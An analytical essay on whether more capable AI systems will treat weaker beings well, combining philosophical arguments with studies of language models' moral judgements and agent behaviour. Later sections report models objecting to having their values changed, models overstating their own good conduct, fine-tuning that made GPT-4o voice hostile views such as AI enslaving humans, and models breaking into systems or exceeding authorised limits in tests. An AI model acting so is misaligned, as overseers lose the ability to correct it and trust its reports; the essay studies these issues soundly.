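Persuasion might also affect an AI much as temptation affects a person. Just as a tired man gives up his principles for a seat, a model might give up its own when, after many people have argued with it, one finds wording that persuades it. Anthropic wants Claude's acceptance of human oversight to withstand "attempts by people to convince Claude that harmful behavior is justified".

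It is hard to say whether either failure is really akrasia. A smoker who says he ought to quit and feels guilty after every cigarette gives us some reason to think he means it. We have no such evidence about an AI, so we can't easily tell whether its words or its actions better reflect what it judges right. This makes Rakić's remedy hard to apply, because training the system to be more consistent might change its actions to match its words, or the reverse.

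Human weakness may also limit the damage that people do. Even a fanatic has to sleep, and may eventually lose interest or come to care about someone else. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that people pursue a reward until their emotions make them tire of it, and then pursue a different one. He was explaining why we might dislike the results if a very powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible aim.

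### Debts and good examples

Rakić thinks post-persons would feel indebted to us for choosing to create them. A few companies have made that choice with AI, and most people had no part in it. The companies also have commercial motives, and Anthropic describes Claude as central to its commercial success. A son might feel less grateful for his existence if he learned that his parents had him to get free help in the family shop, and an AI might likewise feel less indebted to a company that created it partly for profit.

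An AI would feel gratitude only if its training had produced it. Developers who knew how to instill gratitude could presumably train the system to care about people directly. That would be better for most of us, because it would also protect people who had done nothing for the AI.

Crutchfield's argument from exemplars has a similar gap. He assumes that moral post-persons would share whatever makes the best people good. Developers can hold up good people as a standard. Anthropic, for example, justifies asking Claude not to undermine human oversight partly by saying that a good person in Claude's position would do the same. But a system might copy what good people do without acquiring their motives. Socha went on protecting the people in the sewer because he had come to see it as his mission. An AI that had learned only to imitate him might behave well in situations like his and unpredictably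 in others. And no good person has ever been in an AI's position, holding a million conversations at once, so the AI may have no example to copy.

### Machines with better standards than ours

Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, argue that we need clever machines to be good, but don't predict that they will be. They observe that humans do terrible things to one another and to many other sentient creatures, so a superintelligence with our standards of conduct would put us in deep trouble. They therefore want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman", which goes beyond the usual stated goal of AI safety, giving machines values like ours. They also think such machines would "have the smarts for the job" and be better than us at finding the way to a more moral world.

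Dung makes the obvious objection that being able to work out what is right doesn't make an agent want to do it. Price and Vold partly anticipate this with what they call the getting-started problem, which is that we would have to tell the machines what to look for, although we are confused about our own ideals and different communities disagree about them.

Price and Vold also worry about what would happen if the machines succeeded. An AI that allocated resources in a health service might be fairer and more efficient than the senior doctors who now decide, but the doctors would lose some of their discretion. The rest of us might lose the freedom to favour our own groups. Price and Vold ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", and conclude that if we give machines general intelligence, we will have to give them moral authority too. This conclusion goes further than their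 argument. Even if safety requires a machine to have excellent moral judgement, we could ask for its advice without letting it decide, as a hospital does with an ethics consultant.

### Learning what one's makers wanted

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016) finds a reason for hope in the getting-started problem. He points out that the goal of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is much vaguer than it looks. It's unclear, for example, whether staples count as paperclips, or clips too small to hold any paper. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine can't turn all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into more paperclips. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

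It is puzzling how anyone could learn a final goal. If a machine changes the goal for a reason, that reason seems to reveal a deeper goal, and if it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that the machine could aim for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together, without treating any as fixed. He thinks people do something similar. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, he seems to have gained a better goal, not just swapped one for another.

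A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagined Hortense, a woman with the indifference to future Tuesdays that Parfit described. Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her present and future selves conflict so much that she hardly seems to be one person.

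Software can copy and rewrite itself, so Petersen thinks a machine would see no sharp line between a later version of itself and a separate descendant that took over its goals. He argues that it would also see no sharp line between its own earlier versions and its designers, since they gave it its goals. A machine built to make paperclips would fill in the details of its goal by considering what its designers wanted paperclips for. Their goals have no sharp boundary with other people's, so it would end up looking for a goal that was coherent with everyone's. Petersen thinks such reasoning plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

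This could give an AI a reason to respect its makers' wishes even if it felt no gratitude. But an agent can understand what its predecessors wanted and still want something else. A woman who inherits her father's butcher's shop may know why he loved it and still turn it into a vegan café. Petersen could reply that she already has goals, whereas the AI is still working out what its goals are. Even so, something in the AI's design has to make its makers' intentions count as the right answer, and he admits that how we could specify such a standard is a mystery.

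Petersen's argument also makes a stronger case for protecting some beings than others. He extends it to all creatures' goals, but he does so by tracing the machine's goals back to its designers and then to other people. Hens had no part in shaping the machine's goals, so it is less clear why their own goals should count. The case for protecting humans would be stronger at first, but a machine that had redesigned itself many times might come to regard us as distant ancestors, and few people today plan their lives around what their ancestors wanted in 1500.

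Petersen accepts that his argument would fail for a machine with a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making one precisely defined kind of clip. He also considers the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

### Mothers and other sentient beings

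Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, wants developers to build concern for humans into AI systems. In August 2025, he told a conference in Las Vegas that these systems would soon be much cleverer than us and would try to stay alive and gain control, so trying to keep them submissive would be hopeless. He proposed giving them maternal instincts. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him calling a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He expects most AI systems with these instincts to keep them because they would care about us and not want us to die.

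A mother's care for her baby is a better precedent than it may sound, because a baby can't retaliate or offer anything in trade, and most mothers look after their babies anyway. But no one engineered this disposition in human mothers, and Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton doesn't know how anyone could give it to a machine. TechCentral.ie reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. That doesn't rule out producing the same behaviour by other means. An incubator keeps a premature baby warm without hormones, though only while it has power.

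A more serious problem is that maternal love is partial. A mother may love her baby more than anything and still feed him a chicken killed for food. An AI with a mother's devotion to its own users might do terrible things to everyone else on their behalf. Hinton also says only that most of these systems would want to keep the maternal instinct. That may not be enough, given Persson and Savulescu's argument about destructive power.

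The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told Egan that Hinton's proposal was the wrong way to frame the matter, and that nobody should have to give up their dignity. Parents treat a child as less competent than they are, but they usually expect the child to grow up, whereas people would never catch up with machines that kept getting cleverer than them.

Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies should consider building AI that cares about all sentient life, which would avoid partiality toward humans. He thinks this might be easier than making AI care about humans alone, because he expects the AI to be sentient. He suggests that humans feel some empathy for animals because we understand others with the same brain circuits we use to understand ourselves. A sentient AI that understood others in a similar way might extend its concern for itself to us.

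Much of this is uncertain. Many philosophers doubt that such a machine would be sentient, and one that had never suffered might have nothing in its own experience to compare with our suffering. Sutskever's explanation of human empathy is also a conjecture, and he concedes that our empathy for animals may not be strong enough.

Sutskever's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised a different objection, that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, first trillions of them and later quadrillions. If there were a trillion AIs and eight billion humans, we would make up less than 1% of the beings the machine cared about. It might sincerely care about us and still leave us with very little, as in Shulman and Bostrom's examples of digital minds. Sutskever agreed that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He added that it would help to limit the power of the strongest systems, though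 he didn't know how.

### Good judgement under supervision

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tries to describe in detail how an AI system with good values should behave. It generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, because rules often fail in situations that nobody foresaw. By good values it means genuine care together with the practical wisdom to act on it. It wants Claude to understand the relevant considerations well enough to work out most of the company's rules for itself, and to find the best action where those rules would fail. Anthropic also says that it is creating entities whose capabilities may come to exceed ours.

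If being ethical ever seems to conflict with human oversight, Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine the oversight, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Claude need not obey every instruction, but it should not resist the people entitled to check and correct it, for example when they tell it to stop. Anthropic's reason is that training is still far from perfect, so a model could have harmful values without anyone having noticed.

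Rakić concludes that we should defer to beings with better moral judgement than ours. Anthropic instead asks the AI to accept correction from us, at least during what it calls the current period of development. Anthropic's policy is more sensible as long as we can't tell a morally superior system from one that only sounds superior. Vanier's followers had the same difficulty with him, even after knowing him for decades.

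The policy's main weakness is that Claude's willingness to accept oversight comes from the same imperfect training as its values. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's admission that it prioritizes safety mainly because it worries that its efforts to give Claude good enough values will fail. Whatever made those efforts fail might also make Claude resist oversight. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of failing. Both would fail 1% of the time if the failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always occurred together. Accepting oversight is much narrower to teach than the whole of ethics, so it may fail less often, but it would be safer not to rely on training alone for both.

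If the policy works, it will also have a drawback. An AI might correctly see that we treat hens appallingly and tell us so. But if the people responsible for it then decided to retrain it to think otherwise, it would have to let them.

### What an AI could learn from farms

Price and Vold warn that we could not trust even our own AI "if we had taught it that not all suffering matters". We may already be teaching it this without meaning to. Language models learn from Singer's books, but also from recipes, farming manuals and reports of experiments on monkeys, most of whose writers assume that people may use animals. The people who rate a model's answers during training mostly eat meat, so they are unlikely to object when it explains how to fatten a pig.

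The danger to us depends on which general principle a system learns from all this. It might learn that humans matter more than other species, which would be bad for pigs but leave us fairly safe. Or it might learn that more capable beings may use less capable ones when they have enough to gain. While humans are the most capable beings around, the two principles justify nearly the same treatment of animals, so a system that had learned the second might pass every ordinary test. Once machines surpassed us, only the second would permit them to use us.

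A system could plausibly learn the second principle, because people partly believe it. In the experiment by Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, participants tended to favour individuals with higher cognitive capacity, whatever their species. Anthropic also reports that training a model in quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. For example, training a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might teach the model that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. Teaching a model to treat the suffering of pigs as unimportant might have a similarly broad effect.

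A model might equally learn that the powerful should treat the weak well. People write a great deal about kindness to the weak, and often condemn the powerful for abusing them. They also often endorse higher moral standards in writing than they follow, so a system trained on human writing might acquire higher standards than one that learned from what people buy. Developers could make this more likely by training the model to give reasons for protecting weaker beings that would still apply if humans were the weaker beings.

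### Why people expect clever machines to be good

Many people seem to assume that a more intelligent machine will also be a more moral one. Myers and Everett tested this in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants (*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, 2026). In one study, 695 people in Britain read that experts had rated a man or an AI as very low or extremely high in either intelligence or morality. Those told only about intelligence expected the highly intelligent man or AI to be more moral than the unintelligent one.

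In another study, participants rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough that suddenly made him or it superhumanly intelligent. Here, Myers and Everett told the 362 participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They also asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. The results they report imply roughly these changes on a seven-point scale:

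| | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (not significant) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent machine to understand moral norms better. But participants also expected it to care more about people, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis say does not follow. One of the three questions about motivation may have exaggerated the effect, because it asked partly whether the machine would be unbiased. Some participants may have taken "unbiased" to mean accurate, and a more intelligent machine could well be more accurate without caring about anyone.

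Another 365 people said directly how they thought the breakthrough would change Tom or OmegaAI. They expected it to increase both moral competence and moral motivation, and to make either of them more trustworthy and more dangerous. Someone can be both, since we can trust a surgeon and know that she could easily kill us. Across the nine studies, greater intelligence sometimes made an AI seem more dangerous, sometimes made it seem less dangerous, and sometimes made no difference.

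Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI models now tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to developers' safety training, and say that a capable model without it doesn't show the same agreement. People who infer a machine's morals from its intelligence may therefore be roughly right for the wrong reason. They could be badly mistaken if a company cut back its safety work or released a powerful model without any. If the public thinks that more intelligent machines become good by themselves, it will have less reason to demand that work.

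The participants were mostly British and judged short descriptions rather than real systems, so we can't be sure how they would treat an AI they used. But Myers and Everett contrast their findings with earlier research, in which people associated superhuman mental abilities with immorality when a human acquired them through brain technology. They suggest that enhancing humans may seem unnatural to people in a way that improving a machine does not. If so, people may be most suspicious of enhanced humans, even though these would at least start out with human sympathies.

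## How AI models treat weaker beings in tests

Researchers can put the same questions to dozens of language models, from tiny ones that barely follow a conversation to the best available, whereas people who differ in ability and little else are hard to find. Most of these tests record only what a model says about a moral question, but a few record what it does when it has tools and a task to complete.

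### Agreement with human moral judgements

The largest comparisons use the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't avoid killing someone. Their 40 million answers show how much features such as a victim's age, species or social status affected the choice. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto put similar dilemmas to 52 models. Larger open-source models tended to answer more like people, but newer versions of the same model did not reliably do so.

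*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 models and variants, ranging from fewer than 300 million to about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A model ten times larger was on average about 21% closer to human preferences. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones.

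Myers and Everett attribute this kind of agreement mostly to safety training. Takemoto can't rule that out, because he mainly tested models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, since models without that training often give unusable answers. He found that a model's release date made no difference after he controlled for its size, which is slight evidence against the idea that better training explains the trend. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and developers may take more care with their largest models.

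A model that answers like a person won't necessarily favour the weak. People in the Moral Machine tended to spare high-status people over low-status people and the fit over the unfit. Three of the Claude models that bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested had the opposite preferences, so they counted as further from human judgement. Many models also exaggerated the human preference for our own species. Being human rather than a pet raised the chance of being spared by about 60 percentage points when people chose, and by more than 90 when GPT-4 did.

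On a different test, more capable models differed more from human opinion. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) reports how wrong 21 models rated 116 acts, such as laughing at an amputee or taking the car after a curfew. Compared with a sample of Americans, the larger and more capable models from most companies gave less weight to loyalty and authority, and more to harm, fairness and liberty. This difference would probably be good for the weak, who tend to need protection from cruelty more than respect for authority. Kirgis calls the results preliminary, and he can't tell whether the shift comes from ability or from how companies train their models.

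### What models say about animals

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements by imaginary users, such as one who loves his new pigskin jacket. The models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur 49% of the time and for meat 28% of the time, which roughly matches attitudes in Western societies.

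A low rate of condemnation is a failure only if speciesism is wrong, and many people would say nothing is wrong with the jacket. But the result is a problem for Harris's view that better reasoning corrects bias. The models had mostly detected that the statements discriminated by species, so they weren't missing a fact that a more intelligent model would supply.

More capable models did not consistently recognise speciesism better or condemn it more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 30% of the statements as wrong, compared with 19% for version 3.7 and 21% for version 4. For Google's Gemini models, the share fell by about six percentage points with each version. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, recognised fewer than half of the statements as speciesist and had the second-lowest rate of condemning them, but DeepSeek's reasoning model condemned more statements than the company's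 ordinary chat model.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models three tests that psychologists had used on people. On the speciesism questionnaire by Caviola, Everett and Faber, the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3 out of 7, expressing less speciesism than the average American, who had scored about 3.6. But when asked which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always chose one human over a hundred dogs or pigs, and favoured humans even more strongly than adults had.

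The third test, which may explain the difference, involved a human and a chimpanzee dying of the same disease, with medicine for only one. People favoured the human regardless of either's cognitive capacity. All seven models were indifferent when the two had the same capacity. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacity, five models chose the chimpanzee and the other two remained indifferent. Nearly all the models also strongly favoured a more able human over a less able one, while people favoured the more able human only slightly.

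These models seem to have learned, at least in what they say, that cleverer beings matter more. That principle favours humans only while we are the cleverest. The finding is tentative, because the dilemmas emphasised cognitive capacity and gave the models little else to go on. The models might have favoured a different trait, such as height, if the dilemmas had emphasised it instead.

The models don't apply the principle consistently either. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models refused about 95% of the time when the animals were cats, dogs and dolphins, but gave neutral or approving continuations 59% of the time when they were pigs, cows and chickens. Pigs are probably about as clever as dogs, so the difference comes from custom rather than cognitive capacity.

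### Newer scores, and what moves them

*What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (Kaņepājs et al., 2025) introduced the first version of AnimalHarmBench, which used both Reddit questions and artificial ones and had other models judge whether the answers risked harm to animals. A model may give harmless answers only because it has learned to be bland, so Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, since renamed ANIMA, grades moral reasoning instead. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes 26 questions scored on 13 ethical dimensions. The dimensions include whether a model admits uncertainty and whether it prefers actions that reduce suffering, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *ANIMA*.

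Capability doesn't predict these scores well. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but some small "mini" models came near the top and some highly capable ones did badly. *MORU* (Brazilek and McKenna, 2026) tested ten models on compassion towards a wider range of beings, including humans and digital minds. GPT-5.2 came first with 84.4%, followed by the much smaller GPT-5 Mini with 81.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last with 67.6%. One of the two models that graded the answers, GPT-5-nano, is related to the top two and may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

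*Assert, don't describe* (2026) examines how the wording of training text changes a small model's stance on animals. One text might say that there is a moral duty to free animals trapped in a ventilation shaft, because neglecting them is cruel. Its counterpart might say that there is a protocol for removing them, because they could block the shaft. The animals get out either way, but a model trained on many texts of the first kind may take a different stance on animals from one trained on the second. Such differences shifted the model's stance without making it cleverer.

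### Weighing one life against another

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used their choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The more capable models had more consistent preferences, but not especially fair ones. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than a middle-class American's.

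As far as anyone knows, nobody trained GPT-4o to hold these views, and it would presumably deny them if asked directly. But the models had to choose one outcome from each pair and couldn't rate two lives as equal, so slight leanings may have shown up as large differences in value. If the preferences are real, greater capability made them more systematic but not more impartial.

More capable models also tended to object more to having their values changed later, which would matter to anyone counting on being able to correct a system's moral mistakes.

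In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) studied a different kind of bias called omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from inaction less severely than harm from action. They gave several models 22 dilemmas and compared their answers with those of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set the best overall result against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

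A being with this bias would probably not sacrifice one of us to save five of its own kind, the act that Agar's argument gives us reason to fear. But it might also see little need to feed us. The models were, however, more altruistic than people when a dilemma set self-interest against the good of a group.

In a second study with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so they might advise against an action and then, when the question was reversed, advise against refraining from it. Cheung and her colleagues compared versions of models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. If so, efforts to make models harmless may have trained them to treat inaction as the safest choice.

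### Whether models live up to what they say

AI models show a gap similar to the one Schwitzgebel and Rust found between ethics professors' beliefs and conduct, though all the evidence so far consists of answers to questions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about their values, then asked them multiple-choice questions about which course of action to take in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit. The correlation between the values the models claimed and the values their choices reflected was about 0.3. Among 47 people it was about 0.4, so the models were only slightly less consistent.

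The models' choices also reflected nearly identical priorities, whichever company or country they came from, while people's priorities varied enormously. This could be dangerous for anyone who depends on finding an exception, like the fugitive who needed one soft-hearted official out of ten. If all ten officials were copies of one model, or different models with the same priorities, she could expect roughly the same answer from the rest after the first refusal.

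*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values that models stated with the dialogue they then wrote across 4,941 scenarios. The two often failed to match, even when the models first reasoned explicitly about what to do. Models may also abandon a stated concern under pressure. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hid risks to animals in everyday requests, then had a user push back over several turns. The models' answers changed considerably as the pressure continued, and they protected some kinds of animal better than others.

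*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models know their own weaknesses. It covered 12 models and variants on nine evaluations of behaviour, such as how often a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. Each model predicted how often it would do such things in different situations, and the predictions had almost no correlation with what it actually did (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but they did as well, or slightly better, when asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves (0.28). The average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour much better (0.53).

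The most advanced models were better than smaller ones at predicting how AI systems tend to behave, but no better at predicting how their own behaviour differed from that of other models. Models also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that other researchers, including Mazeika's team, have found that stated preferences do predict behaviour in particular settings. Still, a weaker party that asked a powerful model how it would treat them could get an answer that sounds sincere but makes the model's behaviour look better than it would be.

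### What agents do for a customer

The clearest test of how models act towards animals is *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), in which ten models acted as travel agents with tools for searching, checking availability and buying tickets. In one scenario, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and says nothing about animals. The model finds seven options. Two are a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and the other five, including a flamenco show, don't exploit animals.

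Each model made 156 attempts across 13 such scenarios. An agent choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and every other model did much worse. GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came last with 19%. Swapping the prices, ratings and order of the options did not remove the pattern.

Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made the harmful option the best match for the customer's request, so a model that merely tried to please the customer would usually choose it. It would therefore be unfair to treat a worse-than-chance score as evidence of cruelty. Many human travel agents would choose the harmful option too, though nobody has yet tested them on the same scenarios. The models showed little sign of weighing the bull's interests against the customer's, but the only request came from the customer, who wanted a spectacle.

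Brazilek and colleagues then told the models they were working for a company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, but didn't tell them what to book. The share of harmless choices rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, reaching 94% for Claude Opus 4.8. So the models could recognise and avoid the harm, but most didn't until an employer gave them a reason to.

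When nobody mentioned values, the two oldest models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, made the harmless choice about 37% and 36% of the time, while their successors, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, did so only 19% and 21% of the time. But the two old models improved least when the employer was described as ethical, while GPT-5.5 improved by around 70 percentage points or more. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that newer models may be better at following whatever framing they are given. If so, greater capability would help animals when the agent's employer cares about them and harm them otherwise.

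The agents treated different animals just as unevenly. Averaged over the ten models, they avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1%. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%, though a camel's discomfort is unlikely to matter that much less than an elephant's. Brazilek and colleagues found that the models were more careful about an activity when more of the public discussion of it concerned animal welfare (a correlation of 0.58, though across only 13 scenarios).

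Humans may fare better than camels, since people write about human interests constantly. But models that learn whom to protect based on how much the public complains could easily neglect people nobody writes about. They might also have learned a lot about the wrongs people object to now but nothing about wrongs that only a much more powerful being could do to them.

### How easily training spoils conduct

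A model that behaves well can also lose its good behaviour through training that seems to have little to do with morality. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

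The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model's other answers stayed normal. Training the model to secretly harm someone who trusted it seems to have made the difference. The model apparently generalised from betraying a programmer to behaving like an agent that wishes people ill.

These were again mostly things that the model said, and talking about enslaving humans doesn't bring a model any closer to doing it. The result still matters because it suggests that a capable model's decency may not be a settled part of its character. After training on a few thousand examples, GPT-4o presumably still knew right from wrong, but it no longer reliably gave decent answers, even to questions that the training hadn't covered. Training a model to protect one kind of vulnerable being might similarly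 make it kinder to others, but Betley's experiment didn't test that.

### The newest models

Greater capability does not seem to reliably bring better conduct, since the companies with the most capable models still worry about how those models behave. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Earlier that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations.

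Anthropic's own risk rating has also gone up, from "very low" in *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) to "low" in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). One step on a company's own scale is weak evidence, and a company could raise its rating because a model can do more damage, even if the model is no more inclined to do any.

People who set limits for a system more capable than themselves rely on it to respect those limits even when it could get round them. We would be in a similar position with post-persons, though none of these reports concerns cruelty to the weak as such. OpenAI at least found the problem before release, when it could still decide to withhold the model.
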